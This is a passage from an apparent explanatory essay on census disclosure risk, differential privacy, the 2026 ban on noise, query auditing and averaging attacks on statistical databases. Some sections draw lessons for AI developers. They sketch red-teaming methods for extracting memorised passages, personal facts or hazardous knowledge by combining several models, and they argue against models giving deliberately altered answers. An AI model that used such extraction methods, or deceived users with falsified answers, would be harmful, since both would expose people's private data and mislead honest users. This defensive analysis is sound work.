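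Muralidhar's objection is therefore sound for exact ages, and it still partly holds for the 211 million people in blocks with more than one solution, but it doesn't apply to blocks with only one. The National Academies' *Toward a 21st Century National Data Infrastructure* (2024) agrees with the Bureau on the general point, saying the risk of reconstruction has "moved beyond the hypothetical".

### Guessing instead of reconstructing

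In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) estimated how often guesses would be right without using the tables for reconstruction. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, drew new combinations of age and sex at random, and found that someone in the block matched 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone the block's most common race and ethnicity would be correct 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected chance match rate of 40.9%, compared with the 46.48% the Bureau had reported.

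Two other findings supported the same conclusion. The Bureau's match rate was higher in large blocks, where a chance match is more likely, although reconstruction should work best in small ones. When the Bureau experimentally swapped half of all households, its match rate fell only from 44.6% to 42.7%. Ruggles and Van Riper argued that the swap should have made a much larger difference if the matches had depended on real people's records.

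Abowd and colleagues dispute the simulation's method because many random draws could match the same person, while their software lets each real person match only one reconstructed record. But they accept the main point about the national totals. Their 2025 paper compares the attack with two ways of guessing. Both start from the published counts by sex and age, which leaves only race and ethnicity to guess. One always picks the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity. The other picks a combination at random, in proportion to how common each one is in the block.

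| Share of matches with the right race and ethnicity | Reconstruction | Most common type | Proportional guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial list | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, accurate list | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| The exposed minority, commercial list | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| The exposed minority, accurate list | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

Guessing does about as well as reconstruction for the population as a whole, but it nearly always fails for unusual people in blocks with one solution. In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, someone who guesses "white" every time is right for 90% of the residents but wrong for the Asian resident, whose answer the neighbours' answers don't suggest. If the guess is wrong and the reconstruction is right, the extra information came from that person's own census form.

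The researchers used the confidential file to pick out this minority, which a snooper could not do. But a snooper could see who was the only person of a given sex and age group in a block. For all such people, whether or not they resembled their neighbours, Abowd and Hawes report a precision of about 94%.

Kenny and colleagues (2021), who studied the drawing of voting districts, also objected that the Bureau's new system for 2020 seemed to protect little, because they could still predict people's race accurately from the protected tables. The Bureau's reply, as in the smoking example, is that a prediction is not a disclosure if it doesn't depend on the person's own record. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as white alone in 2020, so a stranger can guess a resident's race whether or not that resident filled in the form.

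Under the baseline principle, an attack counts only for what it adds to guesses that could be made without it. In *An in-depth examination of requirements for disclosure risk assessment*, Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023) evaluated several risk measures against a list of criteria. No measure satisfied them all, but comparisons with what would have happened otherwise satisfied the most, and measures of absolute risk the fewest. Ruggles and Van Riper used a version of this principle to dismiss the national match rate, and the Bureau now uses one to show that a minority is exposed.

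### Swapped records and real attackers

Another objection is that solving the tables recovers only the swapped file. The original answers never went into the tables, so nobody can calculate them. Swapping was also most likely to move the households that needed protection.

The Bureau's data support this only in part. Among the matched members of the exposed minority, the swapped file gave the right race and ethnicity about 96% of the time, so swapping had left most of their records in place. More swapping would have greatly reduced accuracy without solving the problem. When the researchers swapped half of all households, the precision for this group was still 78%, and most statistics were far less accurate than under the system the Bureau chose for 2020.

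It is also unclear whether anyone would attempt such an attack. *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of confidentiality in the US census, points out that there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal an identified person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper add that a person's age, sex and race are not very sensitive and are often available from voter lists. Ruggles later argued that a private investigator would give up after finding that most of the reconstructed data were wrong.

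That last argument works for exact ages, but not for the blocks where an investigator can prove that the records match the swapped file. The Bureau answers the point about sensitivity by describing race as an illustration. A similar attack on the household tables might reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child, or a home with more people than the lease allows. Abowd and colleagues did not attempt this, so these more worrying disclosures remain a prediction. The lack of known cases is some evidence of low risk, though a snooper who succeeded would have little reason to announce it.

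The tables almost certainly contained a large part of the swapped file. Even Ruggles and Van Riper write that anyone can rearrange one set of tables into individual records, with near-perfect accuracy except for exact age. The remaining dispute is over how much harm could follow, and whether protecting a few million people from it justified less accurate statistics for everyone.

### Testing all the releases together

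Each 2010 table complied with the Bureau's rules for tables. The Bureau discovered the problem only when it combined many tables and compared the result with its rules for microdata. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by testing its products one at a time. It may offer a chatbot, a programming interface and several older models, and a person who wants a withheld answer can use all of them.

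The developer should therefore attack everything it has released, in combination with other public information. To test whether facts about a person can be pieced together, testers could ask one model for someone's employer and another for their age and town, then check whether the answers together identify them. To recover a particular passage, they could prompt a model from many starting points and join the overlapping fragments into a longer text. For hazardous knowledge, they could combine partial answers from several models with published papers. The effect of the Bureau's two extra tables suggests repeating the attack before each release, because a new model may supply what the older ones left out.

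The Bureau ran its attack after publication, when it could no longer take the tables back. A developer likewise cannot recall downloaded weights or saved answers, though it can change a model that runs on its own computers.

The Bureau also published its code and a sample of the reconstructed records, so outsiders could check the work. This would be harder for a developer to do with hazardous knowledge, because a detailed account of a successful attack might reveal the information the developer wants to withhold. Outside reviewers would probably have to work in confidence.

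### Counting only what the attacker gains

If a model correctly guesses that a man living in Lisbon speaks Portuguese, it may have learned nothing about him in particular. To find out whether a model has leaked a fact about one person, a developer would ideally train a second model without any document that mentions that person and compare the answers, but doing this for everyone is too expensive. The Bureau had the same difficulty, because an exact comparison would have meant swapping and tabulating the whole census again with each person removed in turn. It used its two guessing methods instead. A developer can similarly check how often a simple guess from someone's name, job and town would be right.

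The baseline for a passage is how well a model could predict its wording without having seen it. Many models can complete a standard contract clause, so correctly reproducing a page of someone's private diary is much stronger evidence of memorisation.

A model trained without one record is a poor baseline for hazardous knowledge, because it can usually learn the same thing from other documents. It is more useful to compare what people can do with the model and without it, as uplift trials do.

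The census dispute shows how an average can mislead. Reconstruction hardly improved on guessing for the population as a whole, but it exposed millions of unusual people. Similarly, a model might not help most people who ask about a weapon but greatly help a few who have training and lack one piece of information. A developer that reports only the average would miss those few people.

The choice of baseline can also hide part of the risk. Abowd and colleagues warn that their guessing methods use the published counts of race by block, which may themselves reveal something about people in very small blocks, so their estimate of the gain from reconstruction is probably too low. A developer that compares each new model with the previous one could have the same problem on a larger scale, because each model might add only a little even if the total gain since the first one was large.

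A National Academies panel that studied disclosure in a federal household survey concluded that agencies should consider absolute risk as well as the gain from a release, since absolute risk can be high even when the release adds little to it. Similarly, if people can already find most of a dangerous procedure in a library, the danger is serious even when a model adds only slightly to their knowledge, although refusing to answer would do little to reduce it.

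### Checking the answers

The Bureau could score its attack because it held the original census file and could check whether the race and ethnicity inferred for each matched person were right. A developer can similarly check a particular passage in a model's output against the training text. It can often check a fact about one person against the documents that mention it, though these may be out of date or contradict each other.

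No such file exists for hazardous knowledge. A dangerous procedure may have several versions that work and many more that look plausible but fail. Experts can grade a model's answer, but they may disagree, and an answer that matches no published method might still be correct. The surest test would be to carry out the procedure, which is what the developer wants to prevent. Testers can instead try harmless parts of it, or a safer procedure that requires similar skills, but then they have to judge how far the results apply to the dangerous procedure.

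## Noise in the 2020 Census and the 2026 order that banned it

According to Abowd and Hawes, the Census Bureau decided in 2017 that the methods it had used in earlier decades would not protect the 2020 Census against known attacks. It replaced household swapping with differential privacy, which let it calculate a limit on how much all its noisy figures together could reveal about any one person. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned this and every other use of noise.

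### The definition, and one noisy count

Take two versions of a confidential file, x and x′, that differ in only one person's record. An agency runs one of them through a procedure M, which includes some randomness, and publishes the result. M is differentially private if, for every set E of possible results,

P[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ E].

Here e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy loss. The formula also holds with the two files swapped, so the limit applies in both directions. At an epsilon of 0, each result is as likely with one file as with the other, and the published figures are worthless. As epsilon grows, the figures can come closer to the truth, but the guarantee gets weaker. The guarantee doesn't depend on what a snooper already knows, so it still holds if someone publishes a revealing new list of names ten years later.

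Suppose seven residents of a block are over 80, and the agency wants to publish that count. It can add noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, where an error of z has probability density (ε/2) × e^(−ε|z|). Adding or removing one resident changes the true count by at most 1, so the curve of possible published counts shifts by at most 1. That shift changes the curve's height at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition requires.

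| | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the error | 1 | 10 |
| Range that contains 95% of possible published values | 4 to 10 | −23 to 37 |
| Highest level to which a 50% suspicion about one resident can rise | 73% | 52.5% |

The last row describes a snooper who thinks a certain resident is as likely to be among the seven as not. The published figure can shift those odds from even to at most e^ε to 1.

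The size of the noise does not depend on the size of the count. An average error of 10 makes a count of seven useless but hardly matters for a city's count of 70,000 people over 80.

### Adding up the losses

If an agency publishes two differentially private results from the same file, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the two epsilons. Suppose it publishes a hundred answers to the question about residents over 80, each with fresh noise and an epsilon of 0.1. A snooper can cancel out most of the error by averaging them. The average is about as accurate as a single answer with an epsilon of 1, but the agency has to record a total loss of up to 10.

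This addition rule lets the agency set a budget, which is the maximum total loss it will allow. The agency divides the budget among the figures it wants to publish and stops when the budget is used up. Any calculation that uses only the published results adds no further loss.

*The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) contrasts differential privacy with the older methods. In a table with withheld cells, a snooper who learns one hidden value from another source may work out many of the others. The Bureau also had to keep the details of its swapping secret. With differential privacy, it could publish its code and settings and keep only the random numbers secret.

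For the 2020 Census the Bureau used a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy, which measures the loss with a different number, ρ (rho), that also adds up across releases. The Bureau converted rho into epsilon for the public. The converted guarantee adds a small term, δ, to the right-hand side of the formula. The Bureau set δ at one in ten billion.

### How TopDown works

The Bureau's software for the 2020 Census, the TopDown Algorithm, first produced the redistricting file, which states use to draw voting districts. The file classifies people by race (63 combinations), whether they are Hispanic, whether they are 18 or over, and eight types of residence, from ordinary households to prisons. That makes 2,016 types of person, and the software had to produce a count of each type for each of nearly 5.9 million census blocks. The result was almost 12 billion counts for a country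 of about 331 million people, so most of the true counts were zero.

The software first counts people at six geographic levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. At each level it counts everyone, then adults, then people of each race, and so on down to each of the 2,016 types. It adds noise to each count in the form of a random whole number drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero.

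Counting at every level prevents errors from building up. Suppose a county has 2,500 blocks, and the noise in each block's total has a standard deviation of 5. If the county total were the sum of the blocks, its noise would have a standard deviation of 250. A separate noisy count for the county can be far more accurate.

The noisy counts can't go straight into tables because some are negative and the county counts don't add up to their state's. The software corrects this from the top down. It first finds the national table of non-negative whole numbers that best fits the national noisy counts. It then divides this table among the states so that the state tables add up to it and fit the states' own noisy counts as closely as possible. It divides each state's table among its counties in the same way, and so on down to the blocks.

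As an example of the adjustment, suppose the software has already set a total of 10 Asian residents for a block group with three blocks. The true counts for the blocks are 0, 2 and 8, and the noisy counts are −3, 4 and 9.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True count | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Noisy count | −3 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Closest non-negative fit | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10 |
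| Rounded | 0 | 3 | 7 | 10 |

Finally, the software turns the block tables into a file with one row for each person. The Bureau makes all the published tables from that file, so they are consistent with each other.

The Bureau left a few figures exact, most importantly the state populations used to allocate House seats. It also added no noise to the number of housing units in each block or the number and type of occupied group residences, such as prisons and dormitories, because local officials already see these figures when they help update the address list. In differential privacy, publishing an exact figure counts as an infinite privacy loss. The Bureau left these figures out of its privacy-loss budget, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

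### Setting the budget

A committee of senior Bureau officials set the total budget and decided how to divide it. They asked for the smallest budget that would make the figures accurate enough, rather than starting with an ideal epsilon. Staff looked for that budget by running the software on 2010 Census data, because using the 2020 data would have let the settings themselves leak confidential information.

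The main target was for the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population to be within five percentage points of the census figure at least 95% of the time in towns, reservations and similar areas with at least 500 people. People who draw districts need accurate figures on race for the block groups and blocks they build new districts from. Demographers who update population estimates each year need accurate county figures and more detail on age. Using more of the budget for one set of users leaves less for the other, unless the total rises.

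The total privacy-loss budget rose. The Bureau's first trial file, in October 2019, had an epsilon of 6. The main trial file, in April 2021, had an epsilon of 11.14, which corresponds to a rho of 1.095. After users studied that file, the committee settled on a rho of 2.63. The Bureau announced this as an epsilon of 19.61, with 17.14 for the data on people and 2.47 for the data on housing. Converting the combined rho directly gives an epsilon of about 18.2.

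An epsilon of 17.14 formally lets one person's record change the probability of a result by a factor of about 28 million, which is hardly a limit. This worst case assumes that a snooper makes perfect use of every noisy count that includes the person, and the privacy loss from any one figure is much smaller. Still, the epsilon alone is weak evidence that people are safe, and a better argument for the system is how it performed against the alternatives. Desfontaines argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data most useful among the methods that stopped the reconstruction attack. The Bureau's experiment with much heavier swapping, which was less accurate and still risky, supports this argument.

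### How large the errors were

State totals have no error from noise. The April 2021 settings gave the count of each county's total population about 2.5% of the budget for people. With the Bureau's type of noise, the variance is 1 divided by the budget spent on the count, measured in rho. The standard deviation for a county's total is therefore roughly six people before adjustment, which is negligible in most counties.

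The software divided the blocks' share, about half the budget, among many counts. If it had used all of that share on one count per block, the noise would have had a standard deviation of 1.4 people, so the actual noise was larger. In a block with 29 residents, an error of a few people can matter a lot, especially in the count of a small minority.

No formula describes the errors after adjustment, because they depend on the confidential data. In the example above, the count for the block with no Asian residents can't fall below zero, so over many runs it will be too high on average. Because the total is fixed, the counts for the other blocks will be too low on average. Abowd and colleagues call controlling this bias the hardest part of the project. They add that swapping and suppression also cause systematic bias, which the Bureau never quantified for users.

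Researchers can avoid part of the problem by using the noisy counts from before the adjustment, which have errors of known size. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023) built several estimates of the same statistic from these counts and averaged them, giving the most weight to the least noisy, to get a benchmark for the published figures. The study found that the unadjusted counts were often too noisy to use directly, that the adjustment removed much of the noise, and that the final figures were about as accurate as those from swapping. Both methods could produce relatively large errors for places with few residents.

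### Why users objected

Early trial files alarmed many people who work with census data. The software processed people and homes separately, so a block could have occupied homes but no residents. Demographers often divide the number of residents by the number of occupied homes to get the average household size, and Abowd and colleagues warn that the result is unreliable in thinly populated areas.

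Totals for areas that cut across the six levels had to be added up from parts, each with its own noise. The Navajo Nation, for example, includes parts of many counties in three states. The Bureau responded by treating the tribal areas in each state as a separate branch with its own noisy counts. It also regrouped blocks within the software so that town totals could be added up from fewer pieces.

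Districts were a harder case because nobody had drawn them yet. Republican officials in Alabama sued to stop the new system, but the suit did not prevent the release, and states across the country drew their maps with the noisy data. *Census TopDown* (2022), which used reconstructed Texas data, had found that the noise would not prevent mapmakers from drawing districts of nearly equal population or detecting whether voting was divided by race. Errors in individual blocks mostly cancel out across a district of thousands of blocks. They cancel less in a small town's council districts, so the concern about noise was better founded there.

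Desfontaines thinks part of the anger came from the Bureau's honesty about the errors. Users had treated the swapped figures of earlier censuses as exact, although they weren't. Once the Bureau disclosed how much noise it was adding, demographers had to change how they worked. His explanation is plausible for figures that were about as accurate as before, but it doesn't address the complaints of people who found the new errors in their own small communities too large.

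### The order of 4 June 2026

Department Administrative Order 216-26, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), bans noise in everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. Coarsening, which includes rounding, grouping and ranges, is the preferred method for every product. Suppression is a last resort for when the law prohibits coarsening or coarsening would largely destroy a product's accuracy or usefulness. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) points out that the order took effect immediately, without a public comment period.

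The order defines noise as random values added to a dataset, and doesn't mention swapping or synthetic data (artificial records that a statistical model generates to resemble real ones). The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, published in August, counts both as noise, so the Bureau can't go back to swapping, its earlier method, either.

The ban has exceptions. The Bureau may leave finished products such as the 2020 Census as they are, and may make new tables from internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more. Some statistics on jobs will keep their noise for now because about a dozen states require it in their agreements to supply data. Hart (2026) reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, based on a meeting with the Bureau's leaders, that staff may also still use probabilistic rounding with case-by-case approval, except in the 2030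 Census. For example, a count of 14 might be rounded to 10 with 60% probability or to 20 with 40% probability, so that it is right on average. It is hard to see why this form of randomness is acceptable if the others are not.

### Would the figures be more accurate?

The Department's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, told NPR that "indiscriminate" use of noise had undermined confidence in the Department's figures, according to Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). NPR asked for examples and got no reply. The Bureau's acting director, George Cook, described the aim as publishing more or less what the Bureau collects.

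The Department's better argument is that readers can't see the noise in a figure. "20 to 29" shows how vague it is and a blank shows that something is missing, but a 24 with noise added looks exact. Although the Bureau published its noise settings, Abowd and colleagues admit that accounting for the uncertainty is often difficult, and many officials who use a table won't try.

That argument supports clearer labels as much as a ban. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), a briefing by an association of data users, replies that the order does not guarantee accuracy, since noise often distorts figures less than rounding does. Suppose each of 100 blocks has three Korean residents. Rounded to the nearest ten, every block shows zero, so a new voting district made up of these blocks would appear to have no Korean residents. With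 Laplace noise and an epsilon of 1 for each block, the sum would usually be within about 28 of the correct total of 300.

The critics also argue that the loss of detail will affect small places most. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 residents. John Abowd, who led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy, told NPR that the redistricting data for 2030 would need a complete redesign, and that most mapmakers would probably find the coarser result unusable. He has a stake in the dispute, but the Bureau itself concedes that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups.

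Confidentiality would suffer without that loss of detail. Johnson and Bowen, in *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, say the order moves the Bureau back towards 1980 Census standards, which the Bureau has called insufficient. Grouping ages into bands in the 2010 tables did not stop the reconstruction. An agency can defeat such an attack by publishing far fewer figures, but if it publishes as many as before, rounding alone gives it no way to track the cumulative risk.

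### What has happened since

The first major product the order affected was the American Community Survey, which asks a sample of households each year about more than 40 topics, including income, commuting and health insurance. The Bureau had released the 2024 figures in September 2025. In August 2026 it announced that the 2025 figures would be late and gave no new date. In a September letter to the Secretary of Commerce, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, called the delay a direct result of the order.

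The Bureau released the figures on 29 October, about seven weeks later than usual. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) compared a sample of tables with those for 2021 to 2024. The analysts, at a data organisation in Connecticut, chose tables with small numbers in their cells because losses seemed most likely there. They found no conclusive evidence of systematic changes or missing data.

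This comparison eases the fear that the survey would collapse, but it was an easy test because the one-year figures cover only places with at least 65,000 residents (20,000 for a few tables) and the Bureau is introducing the new methods gradually. It also couldn't show whether the new figures protect respondents as well as the earlier ones did.

The five-year estimates will be a harder test because they cover much smaller places. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the estimates for 2021 to 2025 in January 2027, about a year after the planned date for the preceding set, 29 January 2026 (Delaware Office of State Planning Coordination, 2025). The Bureau expects to complete the survey's transition by 2029, when it plans to publish the first five-year file that fully complies with the order.

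For the 2030 Census, the Bureau plans to publish a trial file in mid-2027 and make its decisions after users comment. Its leaders say they are not discontinuing any products. A new administration could revoke the order before the census, but by then the Bureau will have spent years designing a system without noise.

### Who chooses the trade-off

With swapping, a few officials chose the balance between accuracy and protection in private, and outsiders couldn't tell what they had chosen. Differential privacy required the Bureau to set that balance with a number, called epsilon. Once the Bureau published it, anyone could dispute it, including demographers who thought it too small and privacy researchers who thought it too large.

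The number also made it clear that the choice was political. At the meeting Hart describes, the Bureau's Michael Hawes said that finding the right balance "is inherently a policy decision". Hart argues that epsilon was a judgment about acceptable risk, which the Bureau had presented for years as a technical matter. If so, elected officials and their appointees were entitled to overrule the Bureau.

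But the Department could have done that by ordering a larger epsilon. The figures would have been more accurate, and the public could have seen how much protection it was giving up. Instead the Department banned the method, and with it the only measure that added up the risk across releases, so the trade-off between accuracy and protection remains but is harder to see. Hart lists what will replace that measure among the questions the Bureau has yet to answer.

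AI developers make the same kind of choice when they decide how readily a model should refuse questions about pathogens. A developer could state the choice in figures, such as the share of harmful requests it wants to block and the share of legitimate ones it would accept blocking by mistake. Outsiders could then challenge the balance and would notice if the developer changed it under commercial pressure. The census suggests that publishing such figures will also attract opposition, and that a safeguard can lose political support even when it works as designed.

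Epsilon limits the influence of one record, so it suits a passage that appears in a single training document, and developers have trained language models with such a guarantee. The guarantee is weaker for a fact about one person that appears in many documents. If each document has an epsilon of 0.1, fifty documents together have an epsilon of 5, which means that including or removing all fifty could change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 148. For hazardous knowledge spread across thousands of papers, the guarantee offers practically no protection, because it is designed to leave general findings intact.

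### Why a model should not give altered answers

A developer might copy the Bureau more directly and have a model alter dangerous answers slightly, for example by changing a temperature or leaving out a step. One advantage is that someone who believes a false answer may waste months on it, whereas a user who is refused knows the model is holding something back and can look elsewhere.

The comparison with census noise fails, however, because census users know that the noise is there and how large it tends to be, so they can allow for it or add up many counts until it mostly disappears. If a model replaces one chemical with another in a procedure, the user has no average error to calculate and can't get closer to the truth by combining the answer with others. A small change may make no difference or may cause an explosion.

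Honest users would bear much of the harm. A hospital pharmacist might ask about the same toxin as a poisoner, or a laboratory safety officer about the same reaction as a bomb-maker. If the model can't tell them apart, it will mislead the honest users too. People without training are the least able to notice the mistake. They may include the most careless attackers, but they also include students and worried parents.

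The Bureau could announce that it added noise without weakening the protection. If a developer announced that its model gives deliberately false answers, attackers would know to check them, and everyone else would have a reason to doubt any of its answers about chemistry or medicine. If the developer kept this secret and users found out, they would have even less reason to trust the model.

A skilled attacker could often find the alteration. Asking the same question in several ways might produce different false details, and checking the answers against a textbook or another company's model would show which details were wrong. The disagreement would also reveal which step the developer considered most important. The developer could make the model repeat the same false detail every time, but the attacker could then correct it with a single reliable source.

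Altering the other kinds of content causes different harms. A false home address could send an angry stranger to someone else's home, and a false diagnosis is a damaging claim about a real person. An altered passage from a book or an email attributes words to its author that they didn't write. In all these cases, a developer can have the model decline to answer or give a less detailed but true answer, which protects the information without deceiving anyone.

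## Deciding which questions a statistical database may answer

Some agencies let users put their own questions to confidential data, and software answers automatically. Suppose a database gives the total salary of any group of employees that a user describes. A user asks for the total for a department of 40 people, which is $2,900,000, and then for the total for everyone in it except the director, which is $2,680,000. Each total covers a large group and is harmless by itself, but subtracting the second from the first reveals that the director earns $220,000. Statisticians call this a differencing attack.

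### Why minimum group sizes fail

Refusing questions about very small groups does not keep records safe, although many early designers believed it did. The rule doesn't protect the director, because the two groups have 40 and 39 members. In 1979, *The Tracker*, by Denning, Denning and Schwartz, showed that the rule fails for almost any database.

In one example, a college has 12 employees. One of them, Dodd, earns $15,000 and is the only woman who is a computer science professor. The database software blocks questions about fewer than two people or more than ten. Without the upper limit, a user could find one person's salary by subtracting the total for the other 11 from the total for all 12. But the software gives the total for the five women, $90,000, and for the four women who are not computer science professors, $75,000, so a user can find Dodd's salary by subtracting the second total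 from the first.

The paper calls a group that gets round the limit in this way a tracker. The four women are a tracker for Dodd alone, but some groups work as trackers for everybody in the database. If k is the smallest group the software allows and n is the number of people, any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members will do. For a hidden group C,

total for C = total for (C or T) + total for (C or not T) − total for everyone.

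In the college, k is 2, so T needs between four and eight members, and the seven men qualify. Dodd and the men together earn $119,000. Dodd and the women, a group that already includes her, earn $90,000. The user adds the men's total to the women's to get $194,000 for everyone. Together, the $119,000 and $90,000 totals count Dodd twice and everyone else once, so subtracting $194,000 from their sum leaves her salary of $15,000.

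Raising the minimum makes the database less useful without making it safe. Trackers of this kind can exist until k exceeds a quarter of the database, at which point the software already refuses half of all possible group sizes. A variant that uses two groups works until k exceeds a third. Trackers are also easy to find. If every category is equally common, often more than 99% of possible groups are trackers, so a user can find one by guessing.

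Denning and colleagues conclude that a database cannot both keep every record completely secret and give exact figures for any group a user chooses. Query auditing protects records by refusing to answer some questions, while TableBuilder, an Australian tool, gives inexact answers.

### Keeping a history of the answers

A limit on group size treats each question separately. *Secure Databases* (Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, 1979) found the same fault in the access controls of its day, which had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Query auditing software keeps that history. Before answering a question, it checks whether anyone could deduce a confidential value by combining the new answer with all the earlier ones, and refuses to answer if they could.

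In the salary example, an auditor would give whichever total the user asked for first and refuse the other. This protects the director, but early questions then limit what later users can learn.

For sums of ordinary numbers such as salaries, software can check this with algebra, as it does for withheld cells in a table. The check is harder when the secret is a yes or no, such as whether someone has a disease. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, a University of Texas lecture, gives an example with four people. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and suppose the database has given three counts:

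x + y + w = 1
y + z = 1
x + z = 1

These equations would have infinitely many solutions if the unknowns could be any numbers, but each must be 0 or 1. The last two equations show that x and y are equal, and they can't both be 1 because the first count would then be at least 2. So x and y are 0, w and z are 1, and anyone who has these three ordinary counts can work out all four people's answers.

Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000), in *Auditing Boolean Attributes*, proved that checking for such disclosures is coNP-complete. No known method for solving such problems is fast in every case. A fast method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

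The result concerns the worst case, and software can audit many small databases quickly, much as the Census Bureau's solver dealt with one block at a time. But a live service has to decide within seconds, and the list of equations grows with every answer. If the check doesn't finish in time, the software must either refuse a question that may be harmless or risk answering a harmful one.

Kleinberg and colleagues also found a simpler test. Nobody's value is exposed if each person has a partner with the opposite value who belongs to exactly the same groups in every question so far. Swapping the partners' values would leave every count unchanged, so the counts can't show which partner's value is yes. The test refuses some safe questions, because counts can be safe even when some people have no such partner.

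### When a refusal gives the answer away

That test looks at the confidential values to decide whether to answer, so a refusal can itself reveal something about them. Shmatikov illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim.

A database holds three people's values, and the auditor must not let anyone learn any of them exactly. A user asks for the sum, gets 15, and then asks for the largest value. If it is 7, the auditor can answer, because the user still won't know who has the 7 or how the remaining 8 divides between the other two. The auditor can also answer if the largest value is any other number above 5. It cannot be less than 5, and if it is exactly 5, all three values must be 5. The auditor refuses only in that case, so a user who is refused knows all three values.

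A refusal can also help reveal someone's value later, if the auditor checks each new answer against its earlier answers but not against what its refusals revealed. Suppose that every value is between 0 and 100, and that the auditor refuses any answer that would narrow someone's value to a range of 1 or less. It refuses to give the sum of the first two values. The user can infer that both are at most 1 or both are at least 99, because no other sum would narrow either value that much. The auditor then gives the sum of the second and third values as 50. The second value therefore cannot be 99 or more, so the first two values are between 0 and 1, and the third is between 49 and 50.

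In a Stanford thesis, Kenthapadi (2006) found that earlier work had overlooked this problem, and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database.

Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim had published a remedy, simulatable auditing, in 2005. An auditor is simulatable if a program given only the new question, the past questions and the past answers could make the same decision. The decision then depends on the confidential values only through what past answers have already disclosed. Users could therefore work out whether the auditor will refuse, so they learn nothing new from a refusal.

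The drawback is that the auditor refuses many harmless questions. Once it has disclosed that three values sum to 15, it must always refuse to give the largest, because all three might be 5. If the values are really 2, 4 and 9, answering "9" would expose nobody, but the auditor can't base its decision on the actual values.

With yes-or-no data, an auditor that must rule out every possible breach without looking at the data has to refuse even the first count, because the count might equal the size of the group and so reveal a yes for every member. Kenthapadi therefore also proposed a definition of a breach based on probability, to avoid the limitations of the all-or-nothing definition. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* takes another approach, in which the auditor works out what each refusal reveals and takes that into account in later decisions.

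### TableBuilder: the same noise for the same people

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) mostly gives inexact answers instead of refusing. In August 2009 it released Census TableBuilder, an online tool for designing and downloading tables of census counts. *A Method for Confidentialising User-Defined Tables* (Marley and Leaver, 2011) explains that the agency designed its noise to withstand differencing and repeated requests. If the noise changed each time, a user could repeat a question and average the answers to estimate the true count.

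TableBuilder prevents this by making the noise depend on which people are counted. Each person's record has a random key. To fill a cell, the software combines the keys of everyone counted in it and uses the result to look up an error in a fixed table. The same group therefore always gets the same error, however the user describes it.

*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) gives an example with six people. Three of them live in Redfern, a suburb of Sydney, and the same three are the only ones in their twenties. A user who asks how many people live in Redfern and then how many are in their twenties gets the same noisy figure both times, so averaging the two answers removes no noise.

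The noise also makes simple differencing unreliable. If each count can be off by two in either direction, the difference between two counts can be off by four, which hides whether the larger group includes one extra person. The software also reports very small counts as zero.

As a result, the cells in a table don't add up to its total. The ABS user guide *Confidentiality and relative standard error* explains that TableBuilder does not calculate totals by adding the cells, and that the inconsistencies can frustrate people. *Statistical modelling under differential privacy constraints* (Cameron, 2024) reports that counts for small areas often add up to much less than TableBuilder's total for the whole region.

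### The attack on TableBuilder

Asghar and Kaafar showed that fixed noise slows an averaging attack but doesn't stop it. Only identical groups get the same error, so a user can ask about many different groups whose true counts are related by simple arithmetic and combine the answers to cancel out the errors.

For ethical reasons, the researchers queried the same algorithm with artificial data instead of attacking the real census. The algorithm used errors of up to two in either direction. The researchers recovered 104 of 107 counts exactly with 100 questions per count, and all 107 with 400, including six small counts that the software had hidden. They also recovered 93% of the counts in a public extract of 32,561 records from US census data, using 500 questions per count, even when the errors could be as large as five.

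Keeping the size of the noise secret would not have helped, because the researchers could work it out from the answers. They recommend publishing it so that honest users can allow for it. They calculated that the noise must grow with the square root of the number of questions, so four times as many questions need about twice as much noise. Any tool whose errors stay within a fixed range will eventually fail if people can ask enough questions, which agrees with Dinur and Nissim's database reconstruction theorem.

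According to iTnews' *Algorithm flaw meant Census responses could be identified*, an ABS spokesperson said the agency had been working with the researchers since early 2017. The spokesperson said it had already reduced the detail available in some versions of the tool, tightened the terms of use and begun to check the logs regularly, and knew of no evidence that anyone's privacy had suffered. Asghar and Kaafar add that the agency told them it would also cap the number of questions each user could ask.

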